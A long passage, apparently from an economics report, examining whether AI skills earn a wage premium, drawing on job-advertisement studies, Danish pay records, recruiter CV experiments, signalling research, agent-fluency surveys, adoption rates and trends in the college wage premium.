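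The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly answering different questions. Advertisements can give a good estimate of average pay for nurses in Ohio even if many omit pay. But a 1.4 percent premium for AI-tool skills depends on small pay differences between advertisements in the same occupation, and these may be inaccurate even when the average is accurate. Some of Batra and colleagues' objections have also weakened since 2023, because more employers now state pay. Advertised pay is probably accurate enough to distinguish a 5 percent premium from a 50 percent premium, but not a 1 percent premium from none.

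Actual pay can differ from advertised pay in either direction. A candidate with scarce AI skills may negotiate more than the employer stated, and advertisements may omit bonuses and shares, an important part of pay in technology firms. In those cases the estimated premium is too low. But an employer may also list an AI skill it hopes for and then hire someone without it at the same pay.

Wage premia also leave out other benefits, so they could understate the advantage of AI jobs. *Pay and Beyond* found that AI advertisements were more likely than comparable ones to offer remote work and parental leave, but no more likely to offer paid leave or help with tuition. The paper cites a study by Cullen and colleagues in which American technology workers would accept an average pay cut of 25 percent for a remote or hybrid job. But remote work is also partly a substitute for higher pay. Since 2022,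 the AI premium has been smaller in advertisements that offer remote work, in firms of every size.

### How a changing mix of jobs moves the premium

The job site JobLeads found that advertisements asking for AI literacy had multiplied while their median pay had fallen by about 4 percent. The median could have fallen without any employer cutting pay, so the drop may not mean that the premium is eroding as the skill spreads.

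Suppose analysts earn $100,000 and support staff earn $60,000, and AI skills add 2 percent to the pay of both. Among advertisements that don't ask for AI skills, 20 percent are for analysts, so average pay is $68,000. The table shows how the measured premium changes with the share of AI advertisements that are for analysts.

| Analysts' share of AI advertisements | Average pay in AI advertisements | Measured premium |
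|---|---|---|
| 70% (first year) | $89,760 | 32% |
| 60% (more support jobs ask for AI skills) | $85,680 | 26% |
| 90% (more analyst jobs ask for AI skills) | $97,920 | 44% |

Average pay in AI advertisements falls by 4.5 percent when support jobs begin to ask for AI skills and rises by 9 percent when analyst jobs do, although the pay gain from having the skill is 2 percent in both cases. Median pay also shifts because it, too, depends on which jobs are in the group.

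JobLeads' result most likely reflects the spread of AI requirements to ordinary jobs, since AI literacy is the least specialised AI skill and employers can ask for it in almost any job. The fall in pay also does not necessarily mean that the premium fell, because the premium would be unchanged if pay in comparable advertisements had also dropped by 4 percent.

Controlling for occupation would remove the effect in this example, because it would compare analysts only with analysts. The effect of a shift within an occupation, such as from senior to junior analysts, would remain.

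### What the trend shows

The Oxford study is the best evidence that the wage premium has risen, because it applies one method to eight years of data. AI skills appeared in 1 to 1.5 percent of advertisements before late 2022 and in nearly 3.5 percent by the end of 2025. The premium was volatile at first and then climbed steadily to almost 30 percent. If both trends are right, demand for AI skills grew faster than supply, and the premium has not begun to erode.

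However, the premium in that series is not adjusted for occupation or employer. It would show the same rise if AI advertisements shifted towards better-paid occupations, and the new laws on stating pay could also produce that rise. The series also combines jobs that use AI tools with jobs that build AI systems. A growing shortage of machine-learning engineers could therefore raise the combined premium while the premium for using AI tools stayed flat or fell.

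Studies with stricter comparisons show no clear rise. Alekseeva and colleagues found a premium of 11 percent within firms for 2010 to 2019, and Koll and colleagues found 7.6 percent for 2020 to 2024. Within narrowly similar jobs, the premia were 5 and 4 percent. The studies used different lists of skills and different controls, so these small declines are weak evidence that the premium fell. But if employers had come to value the same skill far more highly, the later figures should have been much larger. Koll and colleagues report one premium for the whole period instead of one for each year, and their data do not cover the last year of the Oxford series.

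The estimates do provide one indirect sign of erosion. In the strictest comparison, the premium was 2.4 percent under the main definition of a new skill, 3.8 percent when every skill that first appeared after 2011 counted as new, and 4.3 percent when such skills counted only within a three-year window.

The most recent skills pay the most, which is consistent with premia shrinking as skills spread. The small fall from 4.3 to 3.8 percent suggests that the premium for the average skill declines slowly. But these estimates cover all new skills, not just AI skills, and they compare different skills with each other, so the most recent skills may pay more simply because they belong to better-paid fields. The estimates also don't show how the premium for any one AI tool changed from the year employers first asked for it.

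## Pay and hiring of workers who use AI

Danish pay records, unlike job advertisements, can show whether someone who learns an AI tool earns more afterwards. Danes who used AI chatbots at work earned up to 9 percent more than similar non-users, but they had the same lead before ChatGPT existed. In hiring experiments, however, recruiters prefer candidates who list AI skills, though that advantage may shrink as more candidates list them.

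### Danish pay records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Denmark's national statistics office to link surveys of chatbot use to official pay records. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two survey rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024, and about 25,000 completed each round. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, accountants, office clerks, journalists and teachers. The records give each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

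Only about one in five people answered the 2024 survey. To test whether respondents were unusual, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. People who could win more reported about the same chatbot use. But the larger prizes raised the response rate by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so the test is little evidence about people who would never answer.

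Chatbot users earned more than non-users of the same occupation, age, sex and experience, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4 percent if not. The same people already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so an ordinary wage regression would overstate the premium for using AI. German workers who later got a computer were also better paid before they had one.

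To remove this lead, Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay changed for users and non-users. In simplified form, their equation is

log earnings of worker i in month t = a_i + c_t + β_t × user_i

"User" equals 1 for someone who had used a chatbot at work by the 2024 survey. a_i is the worker fixed effect, and c_t accounts for pay growth common to workers of the same occupation, age, sex and experience. β_t is the users' pay lead in month t minus their lead in November 2022. If users earned 9 percent more in both months, β_t is zero.

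The estimated effects on earnings were close to zero throughout. The monthly estimates rule out effects larger than 3 percent. The yearly averages, which also adjust for the slightly faster pay growth that users already had before ChatGPT, rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Hourly wages and hours worked did not change measurably either.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings among daily users, people who had started by the 2023 survey, or those who reported saving more than an hour a day. They also found no effect among workers whose employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and gave training. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

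The Danish study does not rule out a wage gain of up to 2 percent, which would be normal judging by earlier tools. It would probably have missed the small early gains of French computer users, but it would have detected the 3 to 4 percent that Canadian users gained in their first year. Its result is also compatible with the 1.4 percent premium for AI-tool skills in the strictest comparison of American job advertisements.

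### Why the benefits did not reach pay

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that users saved an average of 2.8 percent of their working hours, which suggests they had little extra output to be paid for. It also found that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. Together, these figures imply a raise of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, or about $70 to $160 a year on a salary of $80,000.

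In the later version, 85 percent of users reported spending the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking what the chatbot had written. Employers may have received a little more work for the same pay.

Collective bargaining does not seem to explain the lack of a measurable effect on pay, although agreements between unions and employers cover 81 percent of Danish workers. Many of these agreements leave wages to each firm and its employees. Among workers with an agreement, central bargaining sets pay for 96 percent of teachers, 13 percent of marketing staff and almost no software developers. Developers and marketing staff also reported the largest benefits from chatbots, but their pay did not rise relative to that of teachers, as it should have if bargaining had hidden an effect. However, the estimates for single occupations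 are less precise, and in the earlier version they generally ruled out only effects larger than 6 percent.

Two years is a short time, although most of the workers negotiated their pay every year. The survey also did not record when people started using chatbots, so someone who first tried one in autumn 2024 counts as a user from the beginning. This pulls the average effect towards zero. But people who had started by 2023 showed no gain either, which makes it less likely that late starters explain the whole result.

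A more serious limit is the age of the tools. The records end in December 2024, and the surveys covered chatbots, not AI agents, which may save far more time. If the saving rose tenfold, to 28 percent of working hours, and workers still received 3 to 7 percent of the gain, their pay would rise by 0.8 to 2 percent. A larger raise would require employers to share more of the gain, which they might do if the difference between good and poor users became obvious. The savings in the Danish data were too small to show whether they would.

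Some users earned more by moving to a different occupation. Before ChatGPT, people who later used chatbots changed occupation at about the same rate as those who didn't. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their newest occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. The difference was largest for people moving into IT support and, to a lesser extent, office work, which require no licence and may leave workers freer to choose their own tools. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people who had just changed occupation may also have had more reason to use one.

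From November 2022 to December 2024, earnings of Danish chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This comparison overstates the benefit of chatbots, because most of the other workers stayed in the same occupation and people often change occupation for better pay. A comparison with non-users who also changed occupation would be more informative. Too few users changed occupation to raise the average pay of all users.

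### Finnish engineers

In *Higher earnings through the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), TEK, the Finnish union for university-educated engineers, architects and other technical specialists, analysed 2025 survey answers from 6,438 members with full-time jobs in the private sector. Members who used AI most earned up to 8 percent more than those who used it least, after controls for education, experience, competence level and employer characteristics. Pay rose with weekly use up to at least five hours and levelled off between five and ten hours.

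TEK compared different people at one point in time, so a premium that rises with use does not establish that AI raises pay. The same pattern would appear if better-paid jobs offered more tasks suited to AI. TEK also notes that managers and senior IT professionals lead AI adoption, and that people who learn quickly and like to experiment tend to be better paid anyway.

Selection alone could explain the premium of up to 8 percent among Finnish engineers. German pencil users earned about 5 percent more than non-users in the same occupation, and Danish workers who later used chatbots already earned 4 to 9 percent more before ChatGPT existed. TEK's article gives no premium for an ordinary tool, so the pencil test can't be applied to the Finnish engineers directly.

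AI plausibly improves the work of highly competent professionals, who TEK argues would hardly rely on it otherwise, but employers need not pay for the improvement. Many Danish users reported saving time or doing better work with AI, and their pay did not rise.

The levelling-off could mean that the first hours of practice teach most of what is useful, which would make the skill quick to learn and its premium easy to erode. It could also mean that the heaviest users are specialists whose pay depends on other things. Eighty percent of engineers and architects use AI for less than three hours a week. If the same share holds in TEK's sample, fewer than 1,300 people in it use AI for longer, and the estimates above five hours are based on only some of them.

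The pay of the same members in 2022 would help show whether AI use caused the premium. If the heavy users of 2025 already earned 8 percent more in 2022, the premium is mostly selection, but if they earned no more than others, AI is a much better explanation.

### What recruiters choose

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* reports a CV experiment on 1,725 people with hiring experience, most of them in Britain and the United States, who were recruited through an online research platform in August and September 2025. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and chose which candidate in each pair to invite to an interview. The CVs were for graphic designers, office assistants or software engineers. Some did not mention AI, some listed AI skills without proof, and others also listed a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

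Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal candidate by 8 to 15 percentage points, compared with the 50 percent expected if recruiters ignored those skills. Software engineers gained most and were chosen 60 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 55 to 60 percent for office assistants. Graphic designers who listed AI skills were chosen 55 to 62 percent of the time if they had a certificate and about 50 percent if they did not. In written comments, 44 percent of the recruiters judging designers were negative about AI skills, about twice the share among those judging software engineers.

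AI skills also made up for some disadvantages. A 60-year-old office assistant without them won about 35 percent of comparisons with a 32-year-old, while one with some AI certificates won about half. A university certificate in AI raised the chances of office assistants without a degree by up to 25 percentage points.

Recruiters who used AI daily or weekly chose software engineers with AI skills almost 75 percent of the time, while those who used it monthly or less chose candidates with AI skills 50 to 55 percent of the time, whatever the job. As more recruiters use AI, their preference for candidates who list AI skills could grow.

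The vacancies were imaginary, and the recruiters had nothing at stake in choosing one CV over another. When the two candidates were otherwise equal, the one without AI skills had no certificate of any kind, so part of the gain from an AI certificate may come from having any certificate.

In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov tested real employers by sending 1,185 applications to British vacancies. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* summarises their finding as showing that the value of AI skills depends heavily on context. The applications went out in 2021, before ChatGPT, and featured formal AI qualifications, so the study does not directly test how employers treat today's AI-tool skills. It does show why the gains from the CV experiment may not carry over fully to real hiring.

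### From an invitation to a pay rise

An employer can prefer to interview candidates with AI skills and still offer them the same salary as other candidates. The employer may have a fixed pay scale, or may value the skill enough to choose between otherwise equal candidates but not enough to pay more for it. Extra interviews raise a candidate's pay only if they lead to a better-paid job or a rival offer to bargain with.

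If listing AI skills raised a jobseeker's chance of an interview invitation from 50 to 60 percent, and job offers rose in proportion, a search that would have taken ten weeks would take a little over eight. The jobseeker would make a one-time gain of less than two weeks' pay, or about 3 percent of a year's earnings. A 3 percent wage premium would bring in the same amount every year.

The gain also depends on what other candidates list. In the table, a candidate with AI skills gets the invitation in 60 percent of comparisons with a candidate without them, and equal candidates each get it half the time.

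| Share of rivals who list AI skills | Chance of a candidate who lists them | Chance of a candidate who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% | 40% |

When every rival lists AI skills, listing them only brings a candidate back to 50 percent, and omitting them lowers that figure by 10 points. Recruiters value the skill as much as before, but candidates now need it just to keep up with their rivals. Adding AI skills helps a jobseeker by 10 points in every row, but in the last row the people who have them are no better off than if nobody had them.

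### When a signal loses its value

The table assumes that recruiters will keep believing what candidates write, but they may stop. In economics, a signal is a visible feature that employers use to guess at a hidden quality, and it works only if good candidates can produce it more easily than weak ones. A degree can be a signal because it takes years of study, whereas a line about AI skills takes seconds to write. In the CV experiment, that line was usually worth nearly as much as a certificate, so weak candidates have a strong incentive to copy it.

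Written job applications have already lost value in this way. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where workers send employers a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal responded to the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The five questions about tailoring counted double. A proposal that the worker had copied almost word for word from another application got no points for tailoring.

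Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher score, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers therefore had good reason to prefer tailored proposals. A score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average winning price was $113.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the same advantage was worth only about $15. Applications per job had doubled, and the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer now had lower scores. A good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully.

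The fall from $26 to $15 per standard deviation understates the loss, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. The value of a point fell from about $9.20 to $3.30, or nearly two thirds. The middle of the later sample is about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. If the decline was steady from the release, the value of a standard deviation would halve in just under two years and the value of a point in about one year. That is much faster than the decline in most skill premia measured so far.

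Good workers lose most when a signal of ability fails. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market and simulated hiring with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19 percent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. Employers had little else to go on, because workers' visible records, such as their ratings, explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

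Individual workers can still benefit from an AI writing tool that makes proposals less informative to employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the tool on the same site raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by 0.38 percentage points, from a base of 7.4 percent, though they call this evidence suggestive rather than robust. Workers who use the tool may look better than rivals who don't, even as employers learn to give less weight to all proposals.

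AI skills listed on CVs could lose value too. Proposals lost value because software began to write them, but a claim to be good with AI tools may still be true. The claim would hold its value if employers checked it, for example with a work test in which candidates use an AI tool on a realistic task and find its mistakes. Employers who can see good judgment directly need the CV claim less, so the higher pay may go to people who do well on the test, whether or not they list AI skills.

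### What employers say and what they pay

The Payscale survey of employers agrees more with the pay records than with the recruiters' choices. Most organisations had added AI skills to existing roles, but more than half had not changed the pay. Employers seem to expect AI skills more often than they pay extra for them. Payroll data are better evidence than a recruiter's preference or a manager's stated willingness to pay for AI skills, because those cost the employer nothing.

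Danish employers spent money on AI without changing pay. By late 2024, 43 percent of workers had an employer who encouraged them to use chatbots, 30 percent had taken a training course, and 38 percent of firms had their own chatbot. Encouragement raised the share of workers who used chatbots from 47 to 83 percent, but pay grew no more for users who were encouraged than for users who were not.

Economic theory suggests that at least one of these two groups should have been paid more. Workers who become more productive without their employer's help can take the skill to a competitor, so the employer should have to raise their pay to keep them. An employer who pays for the tool and the training can claim more of the benefit, but also values the skill enough to reward it. Humlum and Vestergaard are surprised that neither group got a raise. They suggest that workers may accept the same pay because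 chatbots make their work easier or more interesting, or may overestimate how much time they save.

### Exposed occupations and skilled users

Pay across an occupation can fall while its workers who use AI well earn more than their colleagues. AI exposure describes the tasks of a job, so someone in a highly exposed job may never have used AI.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares pay growth in American occupations with different exposure to the technology. It uses official pay statistics for 2018 to 2025 from industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. Pay in more and less exposed occupations moved together before ChatGPT. By 2025, hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 4.9 percent relative to those at the 10th percentile, after controlling for how well each occupation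 suits remote work.

Every version shows a fall, but its size depends on the method. The fall was 6.7 percent in 2024 and did not grow steadily. The average for 2023 to 2025 is 4.6 percent, but it shrinks to about 1.3 percent without the weights that make occupations with different exposure more comparable.

Using career histories from online profiles collected by the data firm Revelio, Azar and colleagues estimate that moves to other employers by workers in exposed occupations fell by 29 percent relative to their level before ChatGPT. They found no clear change in the number of jobs. Workers with fewer outside offers have less bargaining power, so pay can fall before jobs disappear.

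By the first half of 2026, pay for new positions had fallen further, by 10.8 percent. It fell 7.5 percent for junior positions and 3.2 percent for mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions was 1.8 percent and statistically insignificant. Each figure is smaller than the overall one, which suggests that part of the overall fall came from a shift towards lower-paid positions.

In the same profiles, workers who listed a generative-AI skill had starting wages 8 to 9 percent higher than others hired for the same occupation by the same firm in the same area. Suppose an occupation would have paid $80,000 without AI, and its average pay falls by 5 percent to $76,000. If a fifth of its workers have AI skills and earn 8 percent more than the rest, they earn about $80,800 and their colleagues $74,800. The skilled workers then earn only 1 percent more than they would have without AI, despite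 their premium over their colleagues.

This premium is probably not a good estimate of the return to learning AI skills. Most of the starting wages are Revelio's estimates, based on the firm, job title, place, seniority and time with the employer, so two people with the same title and seniority in the same office should get about the same figure. Much of the 8 to 9 percent must therefore reflect better titles or more senior positions among people who list AI skills. Azar and colleagues do not treat the premium as the effect of acquiring the skill, and they also warn that people choose what to put on their profiles.

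Researchers found that starting wages were 1.2 to 1.5 percent lower for everyone in a group when the share of its workers who listed AI skills was 10 percentage points higher. This fits the idea that a skill loses value as it spreads, but firms that were cutting pay for other reasons may have hired more people who listed AI skills.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell after 2022 in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not, so the drop in hiring of young workers was not caused by chatbot use at their own workplaces. A worker cannot escape such a decline by learning the tool, although the tool may still help with a move to another occupation.

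## Fluency with AI agents: which parts may last

The workers in the Danish pay records used chatbots, whereas an AI agent carries out a whole task by itself. Using an agent well depends less on wording a question and more on deciding what to hand over and noticing when the result is wrong. These abilities will probably lose value at different speeds.

### Four abilities in one job

A security analyst who investigates possible break-ins to a company's computers might pass 400 warnings a day to an agent, which looks up each one in the company's records, closes the harmless ones and writes a report on the rest. The table divides what the analyst needs to know into four parts.

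| Part of the skill | What the analyst does | What would reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Operating the product | Connects the agent to the records, sets its permissions and writes its instruction file | A new version, or a switch to a rival product |
| Choosing and specifying tasks | Hands over log-in warnings, keeps anything that involves payroll, and forbids the agent to lock accounts | Agents that work out such limits themselves |
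| Checking results | Rereads a sample of closed warnings and spots the real attacks among them | Software that checks as reliably as an analyst |
| Knowing the field | Knows that log-ins from abroad are normal for the sales team and alarming on the payroll server | AI that knows the field and the company equally well |

Operating the product is the skill most like the prompting techniques that stopped working when new models came out. Knowledge of the field was valuable before agents existed and is useful with any product. Choosing tasks and checking results depend partly on knowing the field and partly on knowing where a particular agent tends to fail.

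Suppose 5 percent of the warnings that the agent closes are real attacks. An analyst who rereads 20 closed warnings has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰), and rereading 60 raises the chance to about 95 percent. This arithmetic stays the same when the company changes agents. But the analyst also has to know enough about networks to recognise an attack when rereading a warning.

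Cybersecurity employers seem to want these abilities. A report on the field, quoted in the human resources magazine HRO Today, found that demand had shifted "from building models to directing and verifying them". In the six months to March 2026, job advertisements with senior titles grew by 65 percent and those with junior titles by 5.9 percent. American advertisements that asked for AI skills offered a median salary 14.9 percent higher than the others. This premium is unadjusted, so part of it is probably ordinary pay for seniority.

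In a national survey, 85 percent of information security analysts used generative AI at work, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The figure includes chatbots as well as agents, but it suggests that employers have little reason to pay extra for someone just because they can use an AI product.

### What employers ask for and offer

Few job advertisements ask for agent skills, but the share nearly quadrupled from 0.06 percent in 2024 to 0.23 percent in 2025, according to Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026). Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* counts more than 86,000 such advertisements in 2025, with a median salary of $153,000, compared with $141,000 for all AI advertisements and $125,000 for information technology in general.

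In Lightcast's data, the raw premium for agent skills is about 9 percent over other AI jobs and 22 percent over IT jobs. Many of the advertisements are probably for engineers who build agents, and Lightcast did not adjust for seniority, employer or place. In NextChapter's data, the pay gap for AI skills shrank by about half after similar adjustments.

Mentions of AI in general are much more common. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, 4.2 percent of American advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI at the end of 2025, and nearly 5 percent did two months later. Fortune (2026) reported that the share in software development was above 47 percent in April 2026, and that the number of advertisements had risen 14 percent in a year. However, a mention is weak evidence of demand for the skill. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) cites Indeed research in which about a quarter of the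 jobs that mentioned AI did so only for show, for example by describing the company as "AI-first".

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compared firms' job advertisements before and after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code. Firms more exposed to agents advertised fewer jobs afterwards, relative to other firms, but their advertised pay grew faster. A firm one standard deviation more exposed raised its average advertised salary by 1.3 to 1.4 percent more over the next two to four months.

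The rise does not necessarily mean that anyone's pay went up, because a small shift towards senior jobs would also produce it. For example, if junior jobs pay $80,000 and senior jobs $120,000, moving 3.5 percent of a firm's advertisements from junior to senior jobs raises its average salary, measured in logs as in the study, by 1.4 percent.

### Where "4.5 times" came from

The most quoted figure on AI fluency in 2026 came from a Google report. According to Fortune (2026), only 5 percent of American workers were "AI fluent", and they were 4.5 times as likely to report higher wages as people in the early stages of using AI. Some retellings exaggerated the finding. The Burning Glass Institute's *Fortune* (2026) reproduces a headline in which these workers are 4.5 times as likely to "have a higher salary". In Dear Hueman's *Only 5% of Workers Are 'AI Fluent'* (2026), a newsletter written by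 an AI agent, they are "Earning 4.5x More".

*The Path to AI Fluency* (Google/Ipsos, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 4,464 American employees. Ipsos asked those who used AI at work which of several benefits they thought it had brought them. Eighteen percent of the fluent group chose higher wages or compensation benefits, compared with 4 percent of the other AI users. The fluent group was therefore 4.5 times as likely to report this gain, but the report gives no figure for what anyone earned.

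If everyone who reported higher pay had received a 5 percent raise, the average gain would have been 0.9 percent in the fluent group and 0.2 percent among other users. That 0.7 percentage point difference is about half of Koll and colleagues' strictest estimate of the premium for AI-tool skills.

The fluent group had only 215 members, about 39 of whom reported higher pay. Sampling error alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 3 to 6.5. Ipsos also defined fluency by how much people used AI, and did not test how well they used it. Workers qualified if they had redesigned large parts of their work around AI, or had made smaller changes and used it every week for at least eight purposes, such as writing or data analysis.

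The comparison does not control for occupation, seniority or earlier pay, and it relies on workers to judge why their pay rose. People who use AI constantly and have had a raise may credit AI for it. Across all AI users in the survey, about 6 percent reported higher pay, which is not far from the Danish survey, where about 2 percent reported any effect on earnings. Even in Google's fluent group, 82 percent did not report higher pay.

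### What practice adds

Employers have a reason to pay experienced users more if those users get better results. Fluent workers in Google's survey estimated that AI saved them a median of eight hours a week, compared with three hours for other users. These are guesses. The report also describes the advantage as "an extra 50+ hours" a year, although a difference of five hours a week adds up to about 240.

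People who use AI more save more time, but that does not necessarily mean they are more skilled at using it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*, compared occupations by the share of working time spent using AI. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, workers saved an additional 3.5 percent of their hours, or about 21 minutes for each additional hour of use. If the saving per hour is the same for everyone, heavy users save more because they use AI for longer.

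People seem to find more uses for AI as they gain experience. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed almost 14,000 American workers about the tasks in their jobs. Those who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The researchers suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn AI for an obvious purpose and then apply it elsewhere. However, people who started early may also be keener on new tools.

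If that explanation is right, some of what a worker learns with one agent carries over to the next, and switching products is easier than starting from nothing. But none of these surveys measures the quality of the work. Jahani and colleagues did measure results in their image experiment, where people of all skill levels adapted to a better model within a session of less than half an hour.

### How fast people are taking up AI

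The same research team asks employed Americans every quarter whether they use generative AI for their job. The question is copied from the one that the Current Population Survey asked about computers from 1984. The table compares the results, taken from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, with Valletta's figures for computers. Years are counted from the first IBM PC in 1981 for computers and from ChatGPT in 2022 for generative AI.

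| Years since launch | Workers using a computer | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no data | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |
| 3.5 | no data | 45% |
| 8 | 37% | |
| 12 | 47% | |
| 22 | 57% | |

Generative AI took three and a half years to reach a share of workers that computers reached in about twelve. The comparison is less certain for the early period because Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, put the share in late 2024 at about 27 percent, several points below the current series. They attribute the fast spread outside work partly to cost, since computers were expensive and many AI products are free or cheap.

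Generative AI use is highest in the jobs and industries where agents are likely to matter most. According to FRED, the share of managers using generative AI at work rose from 50 to 72 percent in the year to spring 2026. Among workers in professional, scientific and technical services, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent.

Adoption this fast could lower a premium quickly unless demand keeps pace. In the year to spring 2026, the ratio of AI users to non-users rose by 42 log points. The corresponding ratio for computers rose by about 12 log points a year from 1984 to 1989 and 9 a year from 1989 to 1993. In the supply-and-demand relation, with an elasticity of substitution of 4 as before, a rise of 42 log points lowers the premium by about 10 log points in a year if demand doesn't change. To hold the premium steady, the number of users employers want per non-user would have to grow by about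 53 percent a year.

This calculation treats everyone who uses AI as skilled, which exaggerates the supply of skilled workers. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that only 28 percent of employees in a February 2026 Gallup poll used AI daily or weekly. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". In 40 percent of occupations, at least half of workers use AI, but less than 3 percent of individual tasks reach that level. Only 14 percent of employees in Google's survey said their employer had offered any AI training in the past year.

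Fast product changes also limit the supply of up-to-date users. Claude Code reached version 2.0 in September 2025. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) listed the leading coding agents around April 2026. At that time, Claude Code ran on an AI model called Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and the start-up Cognition offered rivals.

The skills employers name change about as quickly. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that mentions of AI agents and of LangGraph, a tool for building them, rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, while mentions of ChatGPT and chatbots fell. A half-life of about a year for knowledge of one product is therefore a plausible guess. Changes in mentions don't measure that half-life, because someone who learned ChatGPT in 2024 could still apply part of that knowledge in 2026.

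### Which other skills are gaining

Experience is the best-documented candidate for a skill that agents make more valuable. In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, measured how much experienced workers out-earned beginners in 205 American occupations. The gap ranged from less than 10 percent for fast-food cooks to more than 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts, with a median of 40 percent.

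On average, an occupation's exposure to AI had no relation to how fast its pay had grown since 2022, but the relation varied with how much experience raised pay. Where experience brought no extra pay, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with pay growth 0.28 percentage points lower. Near the top of the range, where experience raised pay a great deal, the same difference in exposure was associated with pay growth 0.2 points higher. Davis's explanation is that AI can supply what people learn from books but not what they learn from practice. The differences are small, and they describe occupations, so they don't show what any one worker gained.

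*Practice Makes Perfect* estimates a similar change for individual workers, with less encouraging results for the most experienced. In highly exposed occupations, the return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years of experience, did not change measurably at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 log points at 25. The security analyst with 25 years of practice, for example, may have spent many of them learning to do by hand what the agent now does.

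Job advertisements also favour experienced people. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites Indeed figures showing that advertisements for senior jobs rose 14.7 percent in the year to May 2026, while those for entry-level jobs fell 7.5 percent. About 35 percent of entry-level advertisements required AI skills, and 30 percent of applicants for entry-level jobs had at least ten years of experience. For a beginner in this market, AI skills are more likely to be a requirement for getting hired than a source of extra pay.

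Azar and colleagues found the same pattern in starting pay, which fell most for junior positions. But AI may not have caused all these changes. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the decline began before generative AI could have caused it.

Some employers of AI specialists also ask for nontechnical skills. Lightcast's *Emerging skills in AI jobs* reports that demand for working across departments nearly doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025 and more than doubled again by the fourth. Demand for managing stakeholders (the people a project affects) followed a similar pattern. Lightcast also reports that median pay in AI advertisements that list "trustworthiness" rose from $84,400 in 2022 to $181,100 in 2025. This is probably because the word now appears in advertisements for different jobs, not because employers pay twice as much for the trait.

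Workers also say that harder tasks are taking up more of their time. Washington University in St. Louis reports a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans by its doctoral students Kim, Mester and Sun. People who saw AI as a complement to their work said they put in more effort than before because AI took over the easier tasks. Experienced workers were also training hard with AI. If the people with the most field knowledge learn the tools too, knowledge of the tools alone will be worth less.

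### Why education may not gain this time

Computers seem to have raised the value of a degree, and by 2001 the computer premium was much larger for graduates than for other workers. Valletta and MacDonald (2004) expected graduates who used computers to receive most of the gains from productivity growth. One might therefore expect AI agents to favour graduates too.

The American college wage premium is falling. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*, a September 2026 paper by Azar and colleagues, found that graduates earned about 87 percent more than other workers in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026 (log premiums of 0.626 and 0.575). After allowing for changes in the supply of graduates, the paper also found the first sustained fall in relative demand for them in a series that starts in 1914.

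The paper links about 28 percent of the drop, or about 1.4 of the 5.1 log points, to AI exposure. Wages grew more slowly in exposed occupations, and graduates are more likely to work in them. Azar and colleagues call the pattern noncausal, and the economics blogger who published the abstract on Marginal Revolution doubts that AI is driving the change. McKay (2025) argues in *What happened to the college wage premium?* that the premium had stopped growing well before ChatGPT because demand for graduates had slowed.

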